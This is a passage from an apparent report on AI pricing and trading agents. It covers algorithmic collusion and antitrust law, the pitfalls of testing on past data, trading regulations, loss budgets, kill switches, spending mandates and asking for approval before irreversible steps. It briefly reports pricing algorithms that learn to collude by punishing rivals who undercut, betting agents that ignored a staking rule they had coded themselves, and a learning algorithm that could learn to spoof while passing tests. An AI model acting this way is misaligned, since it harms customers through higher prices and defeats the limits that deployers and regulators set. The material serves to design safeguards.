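Of the 300 participants, 100 had no pricing program, 100 could hand over pricing to one completely, and 100 could take its advice but override it. Between 45% and 86% of those with access to the program used it, depending on the group and the stage of the experiment. More people accepted it when they could override it, and use fell as participants gained experience. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with the program than in the group without it. People kept overriding the program's recommendations and undercutting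 its prices, which made it less attractive to others.

This suggests that simulations in which every seller uses an algorithm overstate the danger where people can opt out or interfere. But a company with thousands of products may behave differently from a laboratory participant who tires of the program after an hour. According to Clark and Ershov, suppliers of petrol-pricing software report that a large majority of their customers let it run without intervening.

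### Why the law looks for an agreement

US law against price fixing requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. EU law requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", which is looser coordination that still involves some contact between firms, and UK law is similar. If two kiosks both charge $1.93 because each fears a price war, there is no contact to prove.

There are good reasons for this rule. A high price alone doesn't prove collusion, since costs or demand may explain it. A court would also struggle to decide what to order the kiosks to do. It could forbid each one to consider the other's price, but sellers also cut prices in response to their competitors. Otherwise, the court would have to set the price itself.

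Software changes part of this argument. Clark and Ershov point out that a person's pricing strategy is hidden but a program's is written in its code, so an authority could ban particular rules, such as one that punishes every price cut. This would work better for a repricing rule on Amazon than for a language model, because an inspector couldn't read such a rule in the model's weights and would have to test how the model behaves.

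Independent learning is usually the hardest of the three mechanisms to challenge under current law, and fast fixed rules are nearly as hard. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that antitrust law can't solve the problem, because a single firm with better software can raise prices without colluding with anyone. Shared data and common advisers are easier to challenge because the competitors all deal with the same company. If agents message one another about prices, as some did in simulated auctions, an authority's case would be closer to an ordinary cartel case.

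Competitors who agree to fix prices are liable even if they use software to do it. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, an online seller of posters, £163,371 for agreeing with a competitor that neither would undercut the other on Amazon. The sellers used repricing software to carry out the agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm remains responsible for illegal pricing even if an algorithm chose the prices.

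Even limited contact can be enough to establish collusion in the EU. In the *Eturas* case, also decided in 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system told travel agencies through the system that it would cap their discounts at 3%. The EU's highest court ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it. A shared pricing agent that announces its policy to competing customers could create the same problem, but two agents that only watch each other's public prices would not.

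### RealPage and the new state laws

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. Under the main terms, listed in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage may train its models on landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the rents of competing users, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a monitor. The monitor would stay for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). The settlement contains no fine and no finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States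 DOJ Settles RealPage Case* (2025), and it needed a court's approval.

Common Dreams reports that Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called the settlement a sham because landlords can also fix prices using public data. The settlement's data limits should make it harder for one adviser to coordinate a neighborhood's rents. But they would not stop algorithms from learning independently to keep prices high, since the simulated sellers that learned to punish undercutting saw only public prices.

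Courts have been reluctant to condemn companies just for sharing pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same software. The plaintiffs in that case did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information. Amazon's repricing tools seem even less like RealPage's. The Sling finds no obvious sharing of sensitive data among their users, although some suppliers advertise that their tools avoid price wars.

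Two states have gone further. Since 1 January 2026, California has prohibited the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The term covers any method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Two shops that run the same language model on each other's public prices might fit that definition, but they would break this rule only if they had also agreed to restrain trade. A separate rule forbids coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's price. California also made it easier to start a case by no longer requiring plaintiffs to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

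New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but is stricter. It applies to landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that collects and analyzes data from several landlords. Because the data need not be confidential, the law addresses Hepner's objection for apartments. It would not cover a landlord's own agent that learned only from that landlord's vacancies.

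A government can also regulate price changes directly, without proving collusion. In 2026 Germany restricted petrol stations' price increases, and a single rise at midday replaced the seven or eight daily peaks. According to DICE, an economics institute in Düsseldorf, a comparison of about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change found that margins had gone up, especially on petrol. Two weeks is a short test, but by then drivers had gained only in being able to tell more easily when to fill up.

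## What a test environment can and cannot show

Germany found out how its midday rule affected petrol margins by imposing it on the whole country. Someone deploying a trading or pricing agent can start more cautiously in a sandbox, an environment where the agent can't touch real money or deal with real counterparties. But the agent mostly needs to learn how real counterparties will respond, which it can't observe in a sandbox.

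### Four kinds of test

A backtest runs a strategy on past market data. Paper trading simulates trades at live prices. In a reactive simulator, other programs play the buyers and sellers and respond to the agent, as in the pricing experiments with Q-learning and language models. A live pilot uses a small amount of real money.

| Test | What it reproduces | An error it catches | An error it misses |
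|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Past prices and news | Selling at the bottom of a crash | Use of information from the future |
| Paper trading | Prices as they happen | Misreading live data | Counting on trades that nobody would have accepted |
| Reactive simulator | Responses to the agent | A price that rivals can easily undercut | Wrong assumptions about real rivals and customers |
| Live pilot | Real counterparties, on a small scale | Unexpected fees and rejected orders | Losses that appear only with larger orders |

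The order is rough, because a simulator reproduces reactions only by inventing everyone who reacts.

A trader can usually run all four tests, but a shop can't. If the mug shop has always charged $10, its records can't show how many people would buy at $12. Paper trading doesn't help, because nobody can buy at a price the shop isn't charging. The shop has to simulate customers or try the price on real ones.

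### Knowing the future by accident

Backtests easily let an agent use information that nobody had at the time, an error called look-ahead. Wang measured its effect on a simple rule: buy a share and hold it for a day after good news about the company's earnings or outlook, and bet against it after bad news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. counts as known at the 4:00 close. On 2026 data matched this way, the rule gained $32 per $10,000 trade. When Wang released each headline only at its time of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost $6.70 per $10,000 trade.

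A language model may also remember the period it is being tested on. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was only 0.25, which could be chance.

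Wang also ran the agents on a disguised market, with company names, dates and price levels changed. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna the real names did not improve its forecasts, so its memory may not have helped it trade. A different prompt might draw that memory out, though, so testing a model only on data from after its training ended is safer. For Claude Haiku 5.5, whose training data run to June 2026, that left Wang only about 100 trading days, too few to confirm even an edge of 0.5% a day if returns vary by 2%.

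The choice of shares can also introduce hindsight. The 56 companies in Wang's tests are large today, and an equal investment in each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. An agent that put all its money into a random selection of them would probably have looked skilled.

Software can check for some of these leaks. Wang's benchmark replaces everything after a chosen day with random data and reruns the test. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information from the future has leaked. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check, and it caught 36. It missed the other 12 because the agent made no decisions on the chosen days. When Wang chose days on which the agent did make decisions, the check caught all 48.

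### Gains that come from the whole market

A backtest with no look-ahead can still make an agent seem better than it is, because most shares rise when the market does. Analysts separate the two effects like this:

return above cash = α + β × (market return above cash) + effects of investment style

Here β measures how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with the market, and α is the remainder, which may be skill or luck. If the market beats cash by 10% and β is 0.5, the agent gains 5% over cash even if it chose no shares well.

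In Wang's median run, market and style effects accounted for 78% of the return. In 2022, all six models lost less on average than the S&P 500 fund, which lost 18.6%. These smaller losses don't necessarily show skill, because the agents had only 44% of their money in shares on an average day. In the rising market of 2026, no model averaged more than 8.1%, while the fund gained 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule gained 19.0%.

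Backtests are better at exposing bad habits. As the market crashed in early 2020, the agents cut their holdings from 69% of their money at the peak to 14% at the low. They had raised them to only 42% by the end of June, after most of the rebound. A backtest can also show whether an agent follows instructions. Wang added a line to the prompt asking for 30% cash when markets were uncertain or nervous. The share of its money that a GPT-based agent kept in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by about 30 percentage points on average.

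### A paper account that beat an index fund

Paper trading removes look-ahead bias, because later prices don't exist yet when each trade is made. Jia and colleagues reported a 34.5% gain for their paper account, against 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund, but that gain came from fixed rules, so it isn't evidence about the language models.

The account's 34.5% gain also doesn't show that the rules were good. At one point the account had fallen 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and its return relative to its volatility was lower than the fund's. A portfolio that moved twice as much as the index would have gained roughly 29%. Much of the account's spring gain disappeared in the summer, so a trial that started in June would have had a very different result. The developers also changed the rules during the trial. Earlier versions could borrow, for example, while the last one had a guard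 against spending more cash than the account held. The 34.5% therefore came from a series of strategies, and nobody knows what the final version would have earned alone.

Jia and colleagues also replayed the strategy on past data. Over the same dates, the replay gained 25.8 percentage points more than the paper-trading account. Part of the difference arose because the account completed no trades for a stretch and had leftover holdings that the replay didn't have. A live account's results could also differ from the paper-trading account's.

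In the replays, the version that let a language model set the cash reserve had the highest final return of the three main versions. But the model's advice led to a 5% reserve on nearly every date, and a fixed 5% reserve did about as well. Any deployer could easily run a similar comparison by replacing the agent with a rule that always does what the agent usually does.

### Orders at real prices and real sizes

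Paper accounts can also count trades that would never have happened. An agent that bids $9.99 a share for 100 shares may have to wait behind bids for 5,000 other shares at that price. If only 1,000 shares trade before the price recovers, the agent buys nothing, but a simple paper account may record a purchase and a profit. If the price keeps falling instead, the real order fills and the agent owns shares that are losing value, so the real account makes all of the losing trades but only some of the profitable ones.

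An agent that buys immediately avoids the queue but may pay more than it expected. The simulated accounts in DX Research Group's fleet did not include this difference between the expected and actual price, which is called slippage.

Large orders add market impact, which backtests and paper trading can't reproduce because real prices don't respond to imaginary orders. Wang's benchmark adds an estimate instead:

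impact = daily volatility × √(order size / average daily volume)

For a share that typically moves 2% a day and has $10 million of daily trading, a $1,000 order costs about 0.02%, or 20 cents, to execute. A $100,000 order costs 0.2%, or $200, so an order 100 times larger costs 1,000 times as much. A strategy that earns 0.1% a trade before these costs would therefore make money in a pilot with $1,000 orders and lose money with $100,000 orders.

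Pilots can miss rare faults too. If 1% of an agent's trades go wrong independently, there is about a 5% chance that a pilot of 300 trades will contain no faults. A pilot of that size with no faults therefore suggests that the fault rate is below 1%, but an agent making 10,000 trades a day could still get nearly 100 of them wrong. Knight Capital's fault was on one server out of eight, so a pilot on a single randomly chosen server would have had a seven in eight chance of missing it.

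A pilot may also be too small to provoke rivals. A competitor can ignore a shop that cuts the price of one mug, but it will probably respond if the shop cuts 500 prices.

### Rivals the agent has never met

A reactive simulator can include such responses, but its rivals may not behave like those in the market. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested pricing algorithms that had learned to keep prices high together. When these algorithms faced new opponents, the collusion consistently broke down and prices became competitive. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each algorithm had adapted too closely to the rival it trained with. Collusion survived when they restricted the strategies the algorithms could learn.

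The two station kiosks illustrate the problem. Under their rule of $1.93 after equal prices and $1.47 after unequal ones, they recover from an accidental price cut within two days. If the second kiosk instead copies whatever the first charged the day before, they can still stay at $1.93 as long as neither cuts its price. But a single cut by the first kiosk starts a three-day cycle that never ends, and each earns an average of about $236 a day instead of $338. Under competition, each would earn $223.

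The sellers that Calvano and colleagues trained also lost most of their extra profit, at least at first, when they met unfamiliar rivals. Language models' pricing habits may carry over to new rivals more easily, because the models didn't learn to price against one particular rival. The later evidence is mixed. A Q-learning rival removed most of the markup in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, but mixing language models did not significantly reduce average profits in Lee's.

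A simulator filled with copies of one agent can overstate both the agent's profits and the danger of collusion. Deployers should also test the agent against rivals that someone else developed and against a simple program that always undercuts its price by a few cents.

### Testing rules in the EU and the UK

The main testing requirements for trading algorithms are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. They apply to investment firms, so they don't cover a shop's pricing agent.

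Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from its live trading environment. The algorithm must not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and it must keep working in a stressed market. The firm must also check that the algorithm works properly with each exchange's system. Every year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the peak volume of the previous six months.

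The firm must then limit the algorithm's orders and positions, and the number of exchanges and financial instruments it uses. The European Commission explains that these limits should be cautious and that the firm should watch the algorithm more closely at first, to make sure it performs as expected in live conditions.

RTS 6 also requires pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. They must stop orders with an unusual price, value or size, and limit the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must shut itself off until a designated person turns it back on. A firm needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders, though this can't reverse completed trades. The trader and an independent risk team must both monitor the algorithm in real time.

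*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains how supervisors should apply these rules. It draws on a review that followed the 2022 crash set off by Citigroup's mistyped order, and some of it would have applied to that case. Under the guidance, a firm should check the value of a whole order as well as each slice, and a warning that a trader can override doesn't count as a hard block. The rules also apply when a person approves every order, if an algorithm chose the price, size or timing.

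ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor the law behind it specifically addresses AI. It wants supervisors to check how firms cover AI in their annual self-assessments, and it wants firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It says firms should also consider the risks of trading signals from reinforcement learning and generative AI when they design pre-trade controls.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money comply with RTS 6. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and firms generally introduced algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades that they checked closely. Their simulations were less consistent, and some were unsophisticated or didn't seem to cover a wide range of market conditions. Some firms concentrated on testing whether the software worked and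 looked for misconduct mainly after trading. That could be a serious gap for a learning algorithm, which might learn to spoof and still pass every test of whether it worked.

Firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's simulations, and some didn't know much about how the algorithms had been developed. Most people who deploy language-model agents are in a similar position, since they use a model that another company trained.

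The FCA also supports firms that test AI on real customers through its AI Live Testing program. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the FCA describes many of the group's projects as retail services. A second group of eight firms started in April 2026. Retail Banker International (2026) lists investment guidance and payments by AI agents among the second group's projects, but not trading. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027. Until then, there is little public evidence on whether supervision makes live trials safer.

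### Algorithms that keep learning after approval

None of these rules deals specifically with a trading algorithm that keeps learning after a firm has approved it. RTS 6 requires approval and testing before a "substantial update", which suits software that people revise from time to time. It is unclear whether changes the algorithm makes to itself count as substantial updates.

ESMA's guidance advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain or modify a machine-learning component, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, an algorithm that increases its typical order size by 2% a day will more than triple it in 60 trading days, even though each daily change looks minor.

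ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior. Taken literally, this would include every update by a learning algorithm, and perhaps many of the notes that a language-model agent writes for itself. No firm could retest after each one. It would have to decide beforehand how much the agent's behavior may change before it needs a new test, for instance a 20% increase in average order size. Limits on orders and positions, real-time monitoring and the kill switch don't depend on that threshold, because they apply whatever the algorithm has learned.

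The EU AI Act's definition of AI, which applies to Article 60 on testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, includes systems that adapt after deployment. Under Article 43, a high-risk system can keep learning without a new assessment if its provider specified the changes in advance. But ESMA notes that the Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so trading algorithms don't have to meet this condition.

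In Britain, the FCA published its expectations for AI agents in November 2026. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some products may need authorization at launch, while others may come under regulation later as they evolve. For instance, an agent that starts by comparing savings accounts might later begin moving money between them. The firm would have to notice the change and work out whether it now needs permission.

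## Limits on exploration: loss budgets, order checks and stops

An exploration limit caps what an agent can lose, or do to other people, while it learns. Software or people outside the agent enforce the limit. For example, a broker can reject an order even if the model ignores its instructions. A line in a prompt such as "don't lose more than $500" isn't enough because a model can ignore it, as some of the football-betting agents ignored a staking rule they had coded themselves.

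A deployer can separately limit what the agent may try, how much it may stake, how fast it may act and how long the trial may last. For example, the mug shop could let its agent test prices from $9 to $13, show an untested price to at most 50 visitors a day, change the price once a day and stop after four weeks. Without the price range, a bug could cause the agent to offer mugs at 12 cents. Without the end date, a bad price that loses 30 cents a visitor, or $15 a day at 50 visitors, would lose about $5,500 over a year.

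### Paying for trials out of earnings

A business with a steady income can pay for trials out of what it earns. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a manager who wants to test new versions of a web page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. Their rule compares the agent with a default action, which is whatever the business would otherwise do:

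total earnings so far ≥ (1 − a) × what the default would have earned so far

Here a is the share of earnings the deployer is willing to give up. The rule must hold after every round.

Suppose the default brings in $1,000 a day and a is 0.1. The rule requires $900 a day, so each day on the default adds $100 of slack, and 30 days add $3,000. A day on which a trial brings in nothing uses up $900. The agent can have three such days, with $300 left over. Each further day without revenue uses up the slack from nine days on the default.

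Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the option that ordinary UCB would try next. It then calculates how much slack would remain if this option and all those already tried earned as little as the data allow. If the slack would be negative, it plays the default instead. It assumes that an option with no data earns nothing.

In the mug shop, the default price of $10 earns $1.20 a visitor, so each visitor adds 12 cents of slack. If the shop assumes that nobody will buy at an untested price of $12, each visitor who sees that price uses up $1.08 of slack, and a test on 200 visitors needs the slack from 1,800 visitors at the default price. But if 25% of the 200 buy, the test earns $300 when the rule required $216, and the slack grows by $84. As evidence builds up, the algorithm can count more of these earnings and test more freely.

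A simpler approach is to stay on the default until the slack covers the largest possible loss from learning, and then start exploring. Wu and colleagues prove that in the worst case this multiplies the loss from learning by roughly 1/(a × m), where m is the default's average payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. If a is 0.1 and m is 0.5, that is a factor of 20. Conservative UCB instead adds a loss proportional to 1/(a × m), which becomes a smaller share of the total as the trial gets longer. No algorithm that keeps to the rule can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case.

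*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) reports that Conservative UCB can still be too cautious in practice, staying on the default for a very long time before it explores. In a simulation, a version that knew the true slack learned almost as well as an algorithm with no limit, so the delay came mostly from pessimistic estimates rather than the rule itself. The paper gets tighter estimates by counting what the trials actually earned, less a margin for luck. It also considers checking the rule only every few days, so that an agent can make up for a bad day before the next check. This suits a shop better than a trader, who may have lost everything by then.

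The rule can fail even when the agent obeys it. After a year on the default, the business in the example has $36,500 of slack, enough for 40 days in a row without revenue. Many small businesses would not survive that, so a deployer should cap the slack. The guarantee covers only average earnings, so an unlucky week can push actual earnings below the limit. It doesn't protect customers either, because a pricing agent that learns to keep prices high alongside its rivals will earn more than the default and never come near the limit.

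### When the default earns almost nothing

A trader's default is usually to hold cash. Suppose $10,000 in cash earns 4% interest a year, or about $1.10 a day. If a is 0.1, slack grows by 11 cents a day, and the trader needs more than seven months to build enough to cover one trade that loses $25. As the default's earnings approach zero, 1/(a × m) grows without limit.

The proofs also assume that no option loses money on average, which is reasonable for a shop's revenue but not for trades. A trader could meet this assumption by adding $25 to every result, so that the worst trade counts as zero. But most of the slack would then come from $25 the trader never earned, and the trader's savings would have to cover the losses it allows.

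Setting the loss budget as a share of starting capital is clearer. A deployer with $10,000 might let the agent lose 5%, or $500. The table shows how many losing trials $500 covers.

| At risk per trial | Losing trials covered | If slippage doubles each loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5 | 2 |
| $25 | 20 | 10 |
| $5 | 100 | 50 |
| $0.50 | 1,000 | 500 |

Twenty trials are too few to establish a small trading edge. An agent that wins 55% of even bets is doing well, but it has only about a 6% chance of winning at least 15 out of 20, the number needed to rule out luck by the usual 5% standard. Twenty trials are often enough to expose faults, though. If the software fails to place a protective order in one trade out of ten, the deployer has an 88% chance of seeing this at least once in 20 trades. The deployer would also soon notice if trades that should lose $25 were losing $50.

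An agent that makes smaller bets can gather more evidence within the same loss budget. Confirming a 55% win rate takes about 780 even-money bets, as calculated earlier. If each bet were a single prediction-market contract at 50 cents, the agent could lose at most $390 before fees. But the bets would take more than a year at the pace of the models in *Prediction Arena*, and they would be too small to show how larger orders move the price.

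A loss budget also needs rules about timing. If the software subtracts losses only when trades close, the agent could open 40 trades at once with $25 at risk in each and lose $1,000. The software should instead set aside the $25 when each trade opens. The budget also does little to limit losses if the deployer tops it up whenever it runs out.

### Checks on each order

A loss budget covers the whole trial, but a single bad order can use it up. A small deployer can guard against this with the kinds of pre-trade controls that RTS 6 requires of trading firms.

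| Limit | Example | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | No order above $500 | The agent sends ten orders of $400 |
| Position | No more than $2,000 in any one share | The agent buys five shares that all fall together |
| Price band | No purchase more than 2% above the last price | The agent's own orders push up the last price |
| Frequency | No more than ten orders an hour | The limit blocks an order that would close a losing position |

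Suppose each of the agent's purchases raises the price of a thinly traded share by 1%. Every order is within the 2% band, but after 20 purchases the price is 22% higher. As a remedy, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms splitting a large order into slices compare each slice with the market price at the time of the first one.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, also lists failures it has found at firms. Some firms set limits too high for their business, exempted certain types of order, or had no procedure for lowering a limit after raising it temporarily. Others ran separate checks without adding up the results, so they could miss a customer who sent too many messages across several connections.

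Besides hard blocks, firms use soft blocks, which a person can release. FINRA recommends that staff write down why they released an order and that a supervisor review the reasons separately. It also recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger. A deployer can test a hard block in a few minutes by having the agent's account submit an order just over the limit, at a price so far from the market that the order wouldn't fill if the block failed.

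### Stops and kill switches

An agent can attach a stop to a trade at entry, so that an order to sell is already in place if the price falls. Fixed stops would have helped the simulated fleet. Such a stop also works if the agent later crashes or changes its plan, as long as the broker or exchange holds the order and the agent isn't permitted to cancel it.

A stop doesn't guarantee the sale price. An agent that buys ten shares at $100 with a stop at $97.50 is trying to limit its loss to $25. If bad news comes out overnight and the shares open at $90, the stop sells them there and the agent loses $100. The agent could set a minimum price for the sale, but then the shares might not sell at all while the price keeps falling. When a loss limit has to be firm, a small purchase is safer than a stop, because $25 of shares bought without borrowing can't lose more than $25.

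A kill switch leaves the agent's existing positions in place, and if it cancels every open order, it also removes the stops that protect them. The deployer has to decide beforehand whether to keep the stops, sell everything at once or have a person close the positions gradually. Selling at once ends the exposure to price changes but may cost a lot if the positions are large. The switch should also work from outside the agent's software, since that software may have failed.

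### Estimating the worst loss

Before a trial starts, a deployer can estimate how bad it could get:

worst loss ≈ loss rate × stopping time + cost of closing positions

Stopping time runs from the first bad order to the last, so it includes noticing the problem, deciding to act and getting the cancellation through. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so stopping ten minutes earlier would have saved about $100 million.

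Suppose an agent may open four trades an hour, with $25 at risk in each, while its owner sleeps for eight hours. If every trade fails, the agent loses $800, and closing the last positions might cost another $20, which puts the total well over a $500 budget. At two trades an hour, the total is $420, which fits. If slippage could double the losses, only one trade an hour fits. The owner could instead keep the faster pace and add an automatic stop that triggers once losses reach, say, $300.

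For purchases, the loss rate should count what the agent commits to spend. An agent that can order $500 of mugs an hour could commit $4,000 overnight, and the shop would lose about $2,700 if it had to sell them all to the clearance dealer for a third of their cost.

The estimate is too low if losses speed up, which can happen when several of the agent's positions fall together or when the price drops further as the agent sells. The estimate also depends on how long it takes to stop the agent, which is unmeasured until someone rehearses it. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the mistyped order.

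### Limits that the broker controls

A deployer or an agent that can change a limit may raise it at the wrong moment. For trades in US securities, the law gives the broker control of some limits. The SEC's market access rule, introduced in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, or give customers access to one.

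The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to have controls designed to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. They must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't authorize an agent to switch them off. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

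Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule, and it paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC found that when Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly listed them and checked that they worked as intended. The firm gave too little attention to what would happen if its order router malfunctioned.

The rule limits the broker's exposure, so it doesn't stop a customer who pays cash for bad trades from losing everything, because those losses don't endanger the broker. It also doesn't cover shops, suppliers or any cryptocurrency that isn't a security. A deployer who wants a firm $500 limit on losses can put only $500 in the agent's account and turn off borrowing and automatic top-ups.

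FINRA has begun to address AI agents, noting that they may require new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting which systems they can reach, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). For a trial, restricting access is the stronger measure, because a record of a bad transfer doesn't recover the money.

### Spending mandates for purchases

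A card's spending limit caps how much an agent can spend but doesn't control what it buys. If a bakery owner gives an agent $50 for cake ingredients, the agent could spend it all on candles. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent using a company card can likewise stay within the limit and still make purchases it isn't authorized to make.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has allowed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. If the bakery owner is present, they see and approve the final basket. Otherwise they approve conditions beforehand, such as flour and butter for no more than $50. The agent then fills a basket, signs for it with its own digital key, and sends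 it with the signed conditions.

The merchant must check the basket against the conditions, and the firms handling the payment must check the payment. These checks must run in ordinary program code, not a language model, so that an agent can't get a purchase approved by persuasion. The protocol also recommends that the owner's permission expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may not use the same permission for a second basket unless it has received a rejection of the first. Otherwise, a single $50 permission could pay for ten $50 orders. The specification addresses this last rule to the agent, so a careful deployer would want the payment firm to enforce it too.

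Mandates can only enforce written conditions. If the owner wrote "flour" but needed cake flour, an order for bread flour would pass every check. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, summarizes the problem as "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The owner also needs a cap on total spending, because signing a new $50 mandate every day allows $1,500 in a month.

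The signed records can help establish what each side saw, but AP2 leaves dispute handling to others. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points to this gap for purchases the user didn't approve. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Under AP2, the agent or the merchant may be able to supply the checkout mandate, but the current version has no automatic way for anyone else to retrieve it.

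### Asking before an irreversible step

Some trials are too dangerous to run at any size large enough to be informative. For these, an agent could turn to a mentor, as Cohen and colleagues suggested. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when an agent can avoid catastrophe while asking less and less often. In the paper's model, when the agent asks for help, the mentor shows it what they would do.

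The agent asks the mentor before taking an action that the mentor has never chosen in even a roughly similar situation. It also asks at random now and then, to keep learning. A trading agent built this way would ask before its first trade with borrowed money, or before an order ten times larger than any the mentor had made.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor never would. The proof uses so many separate kinds of situation that the agent never asks about most of them, and an answer about one kind doesn't help with the others. The agent has to guess in the situations it hasn't asked about, and the small risks from these guesses accumulate.

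The agent does much better if the mentor follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and if actions that are safe in one situation are nearly as safe in similar ones. Then, over a long period, the agent's added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's falls towards zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that also have to earn something. The agent's average earnings approach the mentor's, even though some actions are irreversible.

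The number of questions could be a problem in a market. It grows with the number of variables the agent needs to describe its situation, such as the price, the volatility and the size of its position. In 10,000 decisions, the guarantee allows about 1,000 questions if one variable is enough and about 4,600 if the agent needs five, ignoring constant factors. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Among other things, it has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which no existing method can do in general.

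A deployer can still use a cruder form of the idea, with fixed triggers. For instance, the agent might need approval to borrow, to make an irreversible payment, or to place an order more than twice as large as the largest a person has approved. If the limit were instead twice the agent's own last order, the agent could go from $25 to $25,600 in ten doublings without asking for approval.

Even if people read every approval request carefully, the price may move before they answer, or the agent may fail to notice that it should ask. Lobstar Wilde mistook its accidental gift of 52 million tokens for one of its usual small ones. An approval trigger that relied on the agent's own account of the transfer would have missed the mistake, but the wallet's software could have compared the amount with earlier gifts and held the transfer for approval.

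## How much live trial and error a deployer should allow

Software can enforce a loss budget, but someone first has to decide whether the limit should be $50, $500 or $5,000. They also have to decide which actions need a person's approval and whether anyone outside the business should have a say. These decisions depend mainly on who besides the deployer a trial can hurt, and on whether the damage will show up in the deployer's own accounts.

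### The argument for learning live

People who favor live learning can argue that an agent can learn some things only from real counterparties, because a simulation can't reproduce them. They can add that the stake caps the losses and that the deployer, who chose the risk, bears them. On this view, the deployer should therefore be free to decide how much to spend on learning.

The customers and rivals in a simulator are invented, but much of what was learned from the live trading trials had nothing to do with counterparties. For example, Nof1's models read a list of prices in reverse order, a mistake that a sandbox would also have exposed. Some questions may remain after a deployer has fixed such faults, such as how rivals will respond to a price cut, but they justify a live trial only if it collects enough data to answer them. A trial of a trading agent's skill usually doesn't, because an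 edge of 0.05% a day could take 50 years to confirm.

The stake caps the losses only if the agent can't borrow, sell short or promise to pay later. A trader can switch off borrowing, but it is harder to stop a purchasing agent with a $50 card from agreeing by email to buy flour for a year.

Whether the deployer bears the losses depends on the agent's job. If an agent buys $100 of Ford shares, its deployer bears any loss. But if a pricing agent finds that it can charge more, the deployer profits and customers pay the higher prices, though that may be fair when the prices are visible.

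### Who answers for losses now

When an agent loses its owner's money, the owner almost always bears the loss. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* makes customers "ultimately responsible" for their agents' trades, even though it warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". According to Finder, Webull makes users solely responsible for checking every order before it executes, which they can hardly do if the agent trades while they sleep.

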